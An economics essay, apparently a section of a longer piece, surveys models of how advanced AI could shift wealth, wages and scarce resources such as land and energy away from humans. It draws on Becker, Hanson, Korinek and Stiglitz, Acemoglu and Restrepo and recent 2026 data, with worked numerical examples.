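In Becker's model, the ban on debt protects impatient households because they always have their wages. Mitra and Sorger report a 1982 result by Truman Bewley that if households can borrow freely, the consumption of all but the most patient falls to zero after a finite time, because the others have already spent their future wages. If humans were the impatient side, being able to borrow against all their future income could therefore harm them more than having no credit. But keeping their wages would not help them much if machines had pushed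 wages below what people need to live on.

Becker's result describes a steady state, which an economy may never reach. In models that divide time into separate periods, economists found cases where wealth moved in cycles or chaotically, and one where even the most patient household kept running out of capital. Mitra and Sorger prove that none of this happens in continuous time. In their model, the most patient household owns all the capital from some date onwards. The forecast that one party ends up with all the capital therefore depends partly on how the modeller treats time, which is a reason not to take "all" literally.

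Who keeps capital in the long run also depends on who enters the economy. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin assume that new people arrive with no wealth, and find that less patient people may then keep some capital. New human generations are somewhat like these arrivals, although many people inherit something.

If machines can do all the work, the return on capital might not fall as capital accumulates, and that fall is what brings Becker's economy to a steady state. Hayashi describes how, at a constant interest rate, households split into one class whose wealth shrinks towards zero or subsistence and another whose wealth grows without limit.

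Patience alone may shift wealth toward AI only slowly, however. Under the common assumption that utility is the logarithm of consumption, someone without wages spends a fixed fraction of her wealth each year, equal to her discount rate. Her wealth then grows at roughly the return minus that rate. If humans discount at 2%, AI discounts at zero and both earn the same return, AI's wealth grows 2 percentage points faster per year, whatever the return is. Starting with 1% of total wealth, AI would need about 230 years to own as much as humans.

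The answer changes if each side instead reinvests a fixed fraction of its income, say half for humans and nine tenths for AI. At a return of 5%, AI takes about 238 years to reach parity, but at 30% it takes about 46. Differences in saving rates would therefore matter much more under explosive growth, unless humans responded to the higher return by saving more.

Trammell and Patel think patient owners will have help preserving their wealth. Family fortunes have tended to end when an heir spent them, and trusts can already prevent some of this. AI agents may stick to a policy more easily than people do. A human family could use such an agent to guard its fortune, so AI-held wealth would not necessarily have the advantage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel rely on implicit assumptions that are unlikely to hold. Their argument does require wealth to pass safely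 to descendants, and seventy years of compounding requires seventy years without a successful revolution, confiscation, ruinous war or a tax large enough to close the gap.

### Accumulation for its own sake

A discount rate describes how someone trades spending now against spending later, but some agents may never want to spend at all. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economists Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind, and Philip Trammell, of the research group Epoch, discuss a selection argument. According to this argument, whatever AI systems or AI-run firms want at first, those that save and grow will come to hold more of the economy. The economy will then increasingly produce what they want, which might just be more computing power. This requires only a few such agents, and no AI has to attack anyone.

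People who enjoy human company won't necessarily lose out to people who are happy with machines. The long-run outcome depends on whether an owner ever has enough capital, and a taste for human services doesn't settle that. If two people are equally rich, but one wants a human therapist and the other is content with an AI, they have the same reason to save as long as they lose interest in extra capital equally quickly. Neither then overtakes the other. But if one of them always finds a use for another data centre, she saves more and eventually has most of the wealth. Almost all spending then goes to machines, however much the other person pays his therapist.

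Some people already reinvest most of their wealth instead of spending it. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and could have it pay out its profits for him to spend, but he leaves most of his wealth in the company, which builds more data centres. He may not value accumulation for its own sake, since his shares also give him influence over a very large company.

The main objection in the conversation is that preferences rarely work this way. People get rich to live well and be admired, and earlier industrialists ended up building libraries. They also died, and their heirs managed the money badly or foundations gave it away. The reply is that such events may be what has kept a few unusual people from taking over the economy. Such interruptions would become rarer if an owner could live indefinitely or leave her fortune to a trust that shared her aims. AI systems don't die of old age, though their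 owners can switch them off and often replace them within a year or two.

A second objection is that if most people have all the capital they want, the return on additional capital falls, and even the rich have less reason to invest. But a single sufficiently wealthy buyer who always wants more robots can keep the value of robots up.

An owner can also accumulate wealth for a long time in order to spend it on something else later. The examples in the conversation are owners who want political or religious influence and utilitarians who would use a future fortune to create large numbers of happy beings. These owners look the same as someone who loves wealth itself until they spend the money. Rivals for political influence may then use up much of their wealth against each other, while the utilitarian's fortune pays for somebody's welfare. The extreme case is a von Neumann probe, a hypothetical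 spacecraft that uses each solar system it reaches to build more probes. It would have uses for capital as long as there were new stars to reach.

Nobody knows whether AI systems will have aims like these. The selection argument gives a reason to expect systems with such aims to spread once they exist and can keep resources, but it doesn't show that anyone will build one or let it keep its earnings.

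### More machines, less for each

The economist Robin Hanson modelled a fast-growing machine population twenty years before Korinek's talks. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced that growth could rise tenfold or more while wages fell as fast as computer prices. The full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard production function:

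Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is total output and A is the general level of technology. L is labour by humans and by machines intelligent enough to replace them. M now stands for ordinary computers, and K for all other capital. Hanson assumes that the price of computers keeps halving every two years.

An investor who buys a computer has to recover both the interest on her money and the fall in the computer's price. Because computer prices halve every two years, a $1,000 machine loses value at a rate of about 35% a year. At an interest rate of 5%, it must earn about $400 a year. Two years later, the same machine costs $500 and must earn only about $200. Once it can do a person's job, competition pulls that person's wage down to what the machine must earn, and the wage then halves every two years along with the price of computers.

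Growth speeds up because the economy can now produce its own workers. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He lets the human population grow by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%. Before intelligent machines, output grows at

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

Afterwards, the falling price of computers applies to labour as well as to ordinary computing, so 0.02 becomes 0.27 and the slow growth of the human population drops out:

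(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

Output then doubles about every 18 months, but the number of intelligences, human and machine together, grows faster, at about 80% a year. Both rates compound continuously. Ten years at these rates would change the economy as follows:

| | Multiple of starting level after ten years |
|---|---|
| Total output | 90 |
| Number of intelligences | 2,900 |
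| Output per intelligence | 1/32 |
| Human wage | 1/32 |
| Human population | 1.16 |

If everyone consumes a constant fraction of output, consumption per intelligence falls by the same factor of 32. Malthus described a similar process in which a population grows until it reaches the limits of its food supply, but machines multiply much faster than people and can live on less. Hanson notes that wages might fall below what humans need to survive if machines need less.

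Humans could still become rich. If they began with all the output and received only a tenth of it ten years later, each person would have almost eight times as much as before. In Hanson's account, this depends on humans keeping a fixed fraction of capital. That would be hard, because their capital would have to grow as fast as the economy, at 45% a year. People who owned a tenth of all capital and let it grow at the old 4.3% would be richer after ten years, but they would own less than 0.2% of the total, which would make them almost irrelevant as owners.

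The model applies whether or not anyone owns the machines. Investors pay for a new machine only if its earnings will repay them, and Hanson says they can be repaid either by owning the machine or by lending to an autonomous one that pays off its debt. An autonomous machine could keep whatever it earned beyond its debt and upkeep, but competition from newer, cheaper machines would leave it little to save.

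Several of Hanson's assumptions make growth too easy. He assumes that investors can build machines instantly, capital never wears out, and computers keep getting cheaper at the same rate regardless of demand. Other assumptions hold growth down, including diminishing returns when all inputs increase together. He also considers services that people want only from other people. If these keep labour's exponent at 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with total output. The collapse in wages is therefore less certain than the faster growth. In the abstract of a later revision, Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that full automation of production would dramatically raise growth, while wages could rise or fall.

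Hanson defended such rapid growth by citing his projection of historical trends, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every one to two years. That hasn't happened. The United States economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026), which happens to be the rate in Hanson's model before intelligent machines arrive. This is evidence against the projected date, but it doesn't test the model, which describes an economy where machines can already do most human work.

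Newer models give more detail on how growth might take off. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. It accounts for delays in building capacity and for scarce natural resources. But a single planner makes all the decisions for one representative household, so the model can't show one group of owners overtaking another.

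### Machine spending and machine wealth

Korinek's figure of 18% for machine absorption came from the spending side of the 2018 national accounts. He also divided the income side, where gross national product was $20.7 trillion. He assigned $17.4 trillion (84%) to humans as national income and the remaining $3.3 trillion (16%), the wear and ageing of capital, to machines.

Most of the output that machines absorbed went to replacing what had worn out. Investment was $3.6 trillion and wear was $3.3 trillion, so only about $0.3 trillion added to the country's stock. The true addition was somewhat larger, because the wear figure includes roads and other public assets, while Korinek counted public investment under government. Even so, machines can absorb 18% of output while their stock grows slowly.

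Investment has recently been growing much faster than consumption. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports the Commerce Department's first estimates for July to September 2026, as annual rates after inflation:

| Type of spending | Growth, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 3.8% |
| Business investment, excluding housing | 12.7% |
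| Information processing equipment | 37.4% |
| Software | 9.6% |
| Research and development | 7.5% |
| Housing investment | −3.3% |

The department later raised its estimate of overall growth from 3.4% to the 4.3% mentioned above, mainly because investment and consumer spending were stronger than it first estimated. At the rates in the table, business investment grows about 8.6% a year relative to consumption, so the ratio of investment to consumption would more than double in ten years. One quarter is weak evidence for a ten-year trend, and shares of GDP also depend on prices, but these rates point towards more machine absorption. The fall in housing investment makes Korinek's measure a little more accurate, since he had to count houses as machines.

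When spending on equipment rises by 37%, the stock of equipment may grow by much less. Suppose a country has 100 computers, of which 15% wear out each year, and buys 20. The stock grows by 5%. If it buys 37% more the next year, the stock grows by about 11%. The capacity of those computers may grow faster, because newer chips do more work. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the complexity of the largest AI models roughly quadrupled every year in the decade before their 2023 paper, but a few companies can increase what they put into their biggest models much faster than the world can increase its total stock of chips.

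Machines own none of the assets bought with this spending. When a company buys $1 billion of chips, machine absorption rises by $1 billion, and the chips become the company's assets. The company belongs to its shareholders, who are people or institutions acting for people. If the chips prove worth the price, the purchase adds to human wealth. An investment boom can therefore raise both the machines' share of absorption and the wealth of human owners.

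In the formula for the wealth ratio, M₀ is zero as long as AI systems own nothing, and their wealth then stays at zero whatever the growth rate. Almost any positive starting amount would be enough for them to catch up eventually, though. If AI systems started with a billionth of all wealth and their share grew at 30% a year while human wealth grew at 3%, they would reach parity in about 89 years.

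## Land, energy and other resources that cannot be multiplied

If AI came to own half of all wealth, people could still live as well as before, as long as the things they need didn't become more expensive. Firms can build more robots when demand rises, but they can't make more land, so two buyers who want the same plot must bid against each other, and one goes without. In September 2018, Korinek named the scarcity of irreproducible factors, meaning resources such as land whose supply can't be increased, as the mechanism that endangers humanity.

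### What one more machine does to wages and rents

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, start with the short run, before anyone has had time to build more of anything else. Capital, K, works together with labour, which is the sum of humans, H, and machines, M:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Doubling both inputs doubles output. In that case, paying each input its marginal product uses up output exactly. A small additional machine raises output by the marginal product of labour and earns that same amount. Anything that the owners of capital gain must therefore come from the labour that was already there:

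(H + M) × fall in the wage = K × rise in the return to capital

On the island with 100 plots and 100 workers, land takes the place of capital. One machine lowers the wage from 0.5 tonnes to about 0.4975, so the workers together lose about a quarter of a tonne, which the landowners gain. The same thing happens if the other factor is skilled labour or a patent, and its owners get the windfall.

"Labour that was already there" includes earlier machines. When the island went from no machines to 300, income from land rose by 50 tonnes, but human wages fell by only 25. The other 25 came from the earnings of machines, since each machine earned less as more were added. Once machines do most of the work, their owners bear most of the loss when more are added, so owning machines protects people less well than owning land.

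Over a longer period, investors respond to the higher return by building more capital. If they can reproduce both capital and labour cheaply enough, output grows exponentially through accumulation alone, without new inventions, and wages may not fall. But if machines arrive faster than the factories and power stations that go with them, wages still fall for a time, and Korinek and Stiglitz cite a study in which catching up takes decades. If investors expect the machines and build the factories and power stations first, wages can even rise in the meantime.

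As on the island with fixed land, one important factor that nobody can reproduce is enough to eventually limit growth, lower real wages and send the rents to its owners. This factor doesn't have to be an input to production. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and pays $30 for housing. If machines don't change her wage but competition for land doubles her rent, she has $40 left for everything else instead of $70. In Korinek and Stiglitz's version, rich people who live on rents take the homes near the city centre, and workers move further out and spend more time commuting.

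Scarcity also affects what people invent. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, the landowners' share of income rises as land becomes scarcer, and inventions that save land become more profitable. In the long run, the rate of growth depends on how quickly such inventions arrive. On the island with 400 workers and machines, an invention that made each plot as useful as two would raise the wage from 0.25 tonnes to about 0.35. Returning the wage to 0.5 would require making each plot as useful as four.

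Some limits are also far above current use. People use well under 1% of the energy that Earth receives from the sun, as Korinek and Stiglitz point out, and more is available beyond Earth. But if energy use grew by 10% a year, it would reach even a limit 1,000 times its current level in about 72 years.

### The return of Malthus

Korinek and Stiglitz end their paper with a more speculative case in which AI surpasses human intelligence and humans do not, or cannot, own it. Humans and machines then each depend on two technologies, one for producing goods and one for turning goods into more of their own kind. Machines improve at both, while human biology barely changes. Computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every two years.

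Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to do well at first, because machines mostly need materials that people hardly use, such as silicon, and people gain from trading with the machines. Those with a skill or a patent that AI needs gain the most. As machines multiply, they bid for land and energy too, and prices rise beyond what ordinary people can pay. Eventually people consume so little that their numbers fall. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that without countermeasures, humans lose the competition for resources.

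Korinek stated this as a proposition in January 2018 and called it the "Iron Law of Population", or "Law of Iron Population". If the productivity of machines keeps growing, the marginal product of human labour and the number of humans both go to zero, except in three cases:

- Humans remain at the human maximum, because AIs have no property rights.
- AIs have no use for any of the irreproducible factors that go into what humans consume.
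- Human labour is essential for making something that AIs can't do without.

The exception for separate resources fails if humans and machines share even one resource. Machines that ran on sunlight in space might qualify, but a data centre that draws on the same power stations as a nearby town does not. The exception for essential labour holds today, since people still build and repair power stations and chip factories. But human labour is no longer essential to a job once machines can do it at all, even slowly and at great expense.

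### Testing the Iron Law

We can test the exception about property rights in the one-good economy. Neither of the other exceptions applies there, because human labour isn't essential and machines use the same land as people. Let a be 0.5, and let land, human productivity and both upkeeps equal 1, as before. A machine now does ten times a human's work, so Am is 10. Humans own a share θ of the land, and y is total output.

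In a steady state, people's income just covers their upkeep. Because upkeep is 1, their number equals their wages plus their share of the rent:

Lh = Lh × 0.5/y + θ × 0.5y

All output goes on upkeep, so Lh + Lm = y. Output is the square root of effective labour, so Lh + 10Lm = y². If humans own half the land, these equations reduce to

y² − 8.25y + 5 = 0

which gives an output of about 7.59 and a human population of about 2.03 million. The table shows the result for other values. Without machines, the land supports 1 million people.

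| Share of land owned by humans | Humans (millions), Am = 10 | Am = 100 | Am = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.78 | 25.3 | 250 |
| 50% | 2.03 | 18.9 | 188 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wages fall, as the Iron Law predicts. When humans own half the land, the wage drops from 0.066 to 0.0067 and then to 0.0007. But the human population grows along every row except the last, even though machines have property rights in all rows below the first. Better machines produce more from the land, which raises rents, and people who have kept some land can live on those rents. Even 1% of the land eventually supports more people than all of it did before machines.

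In this economy, the human population falls to zero only if people also lose their land quickly. When people hold a small share of the land, their population in millions is roughly half that share multiplied by machine productivity, Am. If Am doubles every ten years, the human share must more than halve every ten years for the population to shrink.

Korinek stated his proposition for an economy with many goods, where machines might become much better at making chips without becoming any better at growing food. The rent people collect would then buy less of what they need, but they could still farm their own land. In the example, half the land feeds half a million people without any machines. That population is much smaller but not zero, so the Iron Law holds only if humans also lose the land.

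Korinek and Stiglitz argue that people might sell their land to AIs because humans may be less patient than AIs, and because AIs may earn more from the same plot. Suppose a plot brings in $1,000 a year. To someone with a discount rate of 5%, that income is worth $20,000. To an AI with a discount rate of 2%, it is worth $50,000, or $75,000 if the AI can earn $1,500 a year from the plot. At a price of $30,000, both would agree to the sale. But if the seller spends the money, her children inherit neither the land nor the $30,000, and their wages may not feed them. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest that limiting such sales may be necessary, which would create a kind of human "reservation". They add that this works only if superintelligent AIs respect the property rights.

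The test also assumes that the human population rises and falls with income, which is doubtful. Suppose the population stays at 1 million and owns half the land. Each person has about 1.95 units to live on when Am is 10, nearly twice what they need, and almost 19 when Am is 100. But if those million people own nothing and Am is 10, each earns about a twentieth of what they need to live, and limiting births doesn't save them.

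Korinek and Stiglitz expect the population to shrink through lower birth rates rather than starvation, because fertility is increasingly a matter of choice. Many people might decide that space and education cost too much for them to have enough children to replace themselves. But birth rates have also fallen in countries that were getting richer, so a shrinking population is weak evidence that machines are outcompeting people for resources. The evidence would be stronger if the cost of housing and raising a child rose faster than people's incomes, and machines' demand for land and energy explained the rise.

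### Comparative advantage and its energy exception

The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024, reposted 2026). He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that people could still have well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage, the principle that producers do best to specialise in the work for which they give up the least. In his example, a gigaflop of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor provides one worth $200. But the same gigaflop could do electrical engineering worth $2,000, so using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. The human doctor therefore sees the patient.

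The example works because the gigaflop can't do both jobs and nobody can get another one. Smith says his argument needs a constraint of this kind, one that limits AI but not humans. Korinek and Stiglitz, by contrast, assume that firms can keep adding machines. If another gigaflop costs $300 to supply, firms will keep adding computing power for engineering, medicine and anything else that brings in more than $300. If the doctor does a fifth of the AI's work, she can then charge at most $60, however much she needs to live on.

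Smith replies that no amount of computing power removes the effect, because a richer society always finds more valuable uses for it, so using it for anything else means giving up more. This is right as long as supply lags behind demand. If suppliers can keep up, competition holds the price near $300 however rich the society becomes. Am I Stronger Yet's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects more broadly that the theory of comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world with strong AI.

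The dispute is largely about how hard it is to make more computing power. Smith points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be the bottleneck. But a factory that costs twice as much can still make computing cheaper if it produces more than twice as much computing power. Econlib estimates that chips can become only about 140 times denser before their parts are one atom wide, though this doesn't limit how many chips the world can make. If costs fell in proportion to density, the $300 gigaflop would cost about $2 at that density, and the doctor could charge about 43 cents.

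Smith makes an exception for energy, since people and machines both need it. If firms could make more computing power just by using more energy, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel or even food. He gives a similar explanation for why horses' comparative advantage in pulling things didn't save them. Their stables took up urban land and their care took up people's time, and both had become more valuable for other uses. Distant buyers have outbid local people before. Farm businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and historians think that growing crops for sale worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

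Smith expects most governments to prevent such an outcome, and in his 2026 introduction he favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres can take. His position is close to Korinek's. Human wages can hold up if chips remain the bottleneck, but not if land or energy becomes the bottleneck, unless someone restricts AI's share.

### Electricity, chips and land in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have been bidding for both kinds of resource. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and the Department of Energy estimated that they could use 12% by 2028, according to *川普打壓綠能竟扯AI榮景後腿？*, a 2025 article from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Over six months, retail electricity prices had risen at an annual rate of 9%, four times as fast as consumer prices overall. The monitor of PJM, the largest American grid, said consumers should stop subsidising AI through their bills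 and proposed that large data centres bring their own power supply. Elon Musk's company xAI had already installed 35 gas turbines near Memphis to run its supercomputer, and locals protested about pollution.

The 9% doesn't isolate AI's effect on prices, since fuel costs and grid repairs also raise them. Electricity supply can also be expanded. For data centres to reach 12% of electricity use by 2028 without anyone else using less, total supply would have to grow by about 9% in five years, or 1.7% a year. Whether utilities can build that fast and who would pay for it are practical questions. If supply can't grow at all, everyone else would have to cut their use by about 8% for data centres to reach that share.

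Chips are similar. In *AI Versus Everything Else* (October 2026), the economist Paul Krugman described a "RAM apocalypse", in which demand from data centres has driven up chip prices and hurt makers of cars and personal computers. High prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, so this shortage is more likely to last years than generations. In Korinek and Stiglitz's terms, it is part of the rough path between the short run and the long run.

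Land comes closest to being fixed in supply, but there is little evidence about competition for it. Fortune (2025) noted that data centres cluster in certain areas and could tighten housing markets there. *AI starving economy of resources*, a forum post quoting a newspaper article, lists land first among the things AI is taking from the rest of the economy, followed by talent, chips, building materials and, above all, money. Neither source shows that data centres have raised land prices across a whole country.

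Korinek predicted something like this in 2018. He listed rising prices for the factors that artificially intelligent agents need most, such as programmers and land in Silicon Valley, among the developments consistent with the rise of these agents. He also expected the goods machines absorb to become cheaper faster than the goods people consume, because the machines' goods take less human labour to make. Growth measured by what machines absorb would then be faster than growth measured by what people consume. The jump in chip prices goes against that pattern, at least for now.

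### Is AI crowding out other investment?

Krugman's main claim is that AI companies are crowding out other borrowers by building data centres. When the economy is close to full employment, savings are limited, so a surge of borrowing raises interest rates for everyone. Government deficits can have the same effect. Krugman calls the AI boom the main cause of the rise in long-term interest rates.

Higher interest rates do little to slow AI, because its equipment loses value so quickly. A chip that loses a third of its value each year costs its owner about $38 a year for every $100 invested when the interest rate is 5%, and about $40 when it is 7%, an increase of roughly 5%. A building that loses 2.5% a year costs $7.50 per $100 at the lower rate and $9.50 at the higher one, an increase of 27%. So a rise in interest rates that hardly affects a data centre's owner can stop somebody else from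 building houses.

The figures fit this account. Portfolio's *Krugman* (2026) calculated from census data that annual spending on data centre construction in the United States rose by about $55 billion from December 2023 to July 2026, while all other private construction fell by about $100 billion. Since the second quarter of 2023, investment in information technology has risen by about one percentage point of GDP, and other private investment has fallen by about 0.85 points. In the technology boom of the late 1990s, both rose. Krugman attributes the difference mostly to foreign investment. It paid for much of the 1990s boom, but he can't find a similar inflow in recent balance of payments data.

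The growth in data centre construction didn't necessarily cause the fall in other construction. Other construction lost nearly twice as much as data centres gained, so builders and materials moving to data centres can't explain the whole fall. The rest must come from interest rates or from causes unrelated to AI.

Economists at Goldman Sachs find a much smaller effect, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). They estimate that AI companies' heavy borrowing has raised other firms' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and has perhaps reduced their investment by $10 billion, which is small compared with AI investment of about 2% of GDP. They see clearer effects in construction, where gross margins on data centres are more than twice those on projects outside technology, so contractors move workers and equipment to data centres. Goldman and Krugman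 may disagree partly because Goldman estimates the effect of AI companies' debt, while Krugman is explaining a general rise in interest rates.

American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* argues that AI could not leave other borrowers without capital, because foreign capital flows in when American savings run short, though it accepts that competition from AI may make capital more expensive. Data on foreign investment could settle much of this argument, and Krugman says they show no surge.

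Even if Krugman is right, much of this shift would not show up in Korinek's accounts, which count both new houses and new data centres as machine absorption. If $10 billion moves from houses to data centres, the machines' share of output stays the same, although people have fewer homes.

The effect on workers is also disputed. Krugman argues that data centres employ very few people relative to the capital they use, so moving investment into them lowers the demand for labour and slows wage growth. Noahpinion's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* replies that building them takes a lot of labour, and that employment is a better measure of construction jobs than the spending figures Krugman uses. Both can be right, because the construction jobs end once the data centres are built.

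The AI boom may not last. AI companies' shares fell in the autumn of 2026, and Fraza's *Пол Кругман попередив про ризик рецесії у США через ІІ-бульбашку*, a Ukrainian news article, reports Krugman's estimate that American shares could lose about $25 trillion if their total value returned to its 2019 level relative to GDP. In Korinek's model, machines' output covers the cost of their upkeep, but in 2026 investors were funding much of the expansion in the hope of later profits. If they lost that hope, AI companies would have to bid less for electricity, chips and land, even if their machines worked as well as before.

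## Automation and labour's share of income

When a company replaces a bookkeeper with software, the money it used to pay her goes to the owners of the software and the computers that run it. If enough companies do this, labour's share of income falls from the roughly 60% that economists conventionally assume for the United States. Whether it keeps falling, and whether workers get poorer if it does, depends on what work is left for people to do.

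### Old tasks and new ones

In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) treat production as a range of tasks. They distinguish automation, which lets machines do tasks that people used to do, from other inventions, which create new tasks in which people have the advantage.

Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks and customers spend the same amount on each. People do 60 of them, so labour's share of income is 60%. If machines take over ten of those, the share falls to 50%. If ten new tasks for people then replace ten that machines were doing, it returns to 60%.

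Total wages depend on output as well as on labour's share of income. If that share falls from 60% to 50%, output must grow by 20% for workers as a group to earn as much as before. Automation that costs barely less than the workers it replaces raises output by less than that, so total wages fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo later called this "so-so" automation.

Automating old tasks and inventing new ones can balance each other because inventors respond to costs. Automation raises productivity more than wages, so human work becomes cheap compared with what it produces. Inventors then have less reason to automate the next task and more reason to find new uses for people. If new tasks are created faster than old ones are automated, wages rise and automation becomes more profitable again. The labour share is stable as long as this correction works. It collapses if capital is so cheap relative to wages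 in the long run that firms automate every task, including the new ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo say there is no guarantee that the correction is strong enough.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that new tasks in the United States appeared roughly as fast as old ones were automated from 1947 to 1987, but only about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. In the example, ten automated tasks and five new ones would leave the labour share at 55%. The actual American labour share fell by a little over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980.

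Economists disagree about why labour's share has fallen. One possible cause is cheaper machinery. Trammell notes in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that capital goods have become much cheaper relative to consumer goods in recent decades. But cheaper machines lower the labour share only if firms buy so many more that they spend a larger share of their budgets on machines. This requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, and a review of 2,419 estimates cited by Trammell and Patel suggests that it is not that high. Automation can lower the labour share without such a high elasticity because it hands whole tasks to machines. The fall might also have little to do with technology. If large firms gained the power to charge more than their costs, the extra profit would lower the labour share even without new machines.

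Measurements of labour's share are also uncertain. A farmer who works her own land earns one income, and statisticians must decide how much of it to count as pay for her work. A decline of four percentage points over forty years is small enough for such decisions to matter.

### Tasks ranked by computing power

Korinek and Suh doubt that new jobs contain anything fundamentally new. They divide work into pieces much smaller than the duties in a job description. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, is a new job, but it consists of defining a goal, writing, reading and judging the result, all of which people already did. If machines can do each of these pieces, inventing another job that combines them won't restore demand for human labour.

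Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding two numbers takes a basic computer one operation, although a human brain uses the equivalent of billions. Walking over rough ground feels easy to people but takes a machine a great deal of computation. As computing power grows, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking. People can do any task, and only people can do the tasks that are still beyond machines.

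The tasks are complements, so having plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. With an elasticity of substitution of one half between tasks, and with units chosen so that a worker without capital produces 1, output per worker is

Y = 1 / (p²/K + (1 − p)²)

Here p is the fraction of tasks that machines can do and K is capital per worker. The labour share is Y × (1 − p)². Both formulas hold when K > p/(1 − p), meaning that each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour. Otherwise, some people have to work on the same tasks as machines, and an hour of human work earns no more than the machine equivalent. With K fixed at 10, the formulas give the following results.

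| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The labour share falls throughout the table, but the wage more than quadruples before falling. Until about 70% of tasks are automated, automation makes people's remaining work more valuable, because machines supply plenty of everything else. After that, too many people compete for too few tasks. Wages fall more suddenly if tasks are harder to substitute for each other. With an elasticity of 0.2, Korinek and Suh find that wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85%. Decades of rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that automation is safe for workers.

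More capital can delay the fall. At 80% automation, doubling capital per worker from 10 to 20 raises the wage from 3.7 to 7.7. Korinek and Suh model this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. But once machines can do every task, the wage stays at 1 however much capital there is.

Whether machines can ever do every task depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. A human brain can carry out only so much computation, which suggests that there is one. Korinek and Suh simulate two cases with such a limit, which machines reach after 20 years in one and 5 in the other, following a range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In both cases, wages collapse before full automation, after about three years in the faster one. Output then grows at 18% a year.

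If the ranking has no top, some tasks always remain for people, and the result depends on how fast machines take over the rest. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, people eventually save 56% of output, and capital can grow by at most 18% a year in the long run. Their formulas then give these long-run outcomes:

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Yearly wage growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
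| 1% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 18% | 0% |
| 12% | 12% | 0% |
| 20% | None, after a collapse | 0% |

In the case where output grows by 18% a year and wages by 12%, Korinek and Suh's 2024 paper gives a labour share that tends to one. That must be a slip, because the share has to shrink towards zero when output grows faster than wages. Workers in that economy get steadily richer but eventually receive almost none of the income.

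Investment took 18% of American output in 2018, so saving 56% would be extraordinary. If people saved 30%, capital could grow by only 5% a year in the long run, and wages would collapse once machines took over more than 5% of the remaining tasks each year. An endless supply of tasks for humans therefore protects workers only if people invest enough to keep up with automation.

A burst of automation could also hurt workers only temporarily. Korinek and Suh simulate one in which AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks but a long tail of tasks remains. Wages collapse, then start rising again around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce. This recovery requires that capital can grow without limit. If production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, labour eventually stops being scarce, even if some tasks always remain for people.

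### The cost of replacing a worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In his model, wages approach the value of the computing power that human work saves. For example, if replacing an accountant for a year takes computing power that could otherwise produce $30,000 worth of goods, no employer will pay her more than $30,000. But she can still earn that much, because her work saves her employer that amount.

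Some work might stay entirely human. Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and includes energy, food and science as examples. Other work, perhaps hospitality, the arts or judging court cases, is supplementary, because the economy can grow without more of it. Firms eventually automate every bottleneck. They may leave supplementary work to people, but only where people charge less than the computing power would cost, so wages for this work can't keep rising forever either.

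This weakens Noah Smith's argument from comparative advantage, in which the human doctor keeps her patients because AI is more valuable in other work. If medicine is a bottleneck and only people practise it, it stays the same size while the rest of the economy multiplies. Eventually, moving some computing power into medicine is worth more than using it for more engineering.

If every task is a bottleneck, total output in the long run is

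output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

where A is what one unit of computing power produces. The labour share is the second term in the brackets divided by the sum of both. As computing power grows and the number of people doesn't, this fraction goes to zero.

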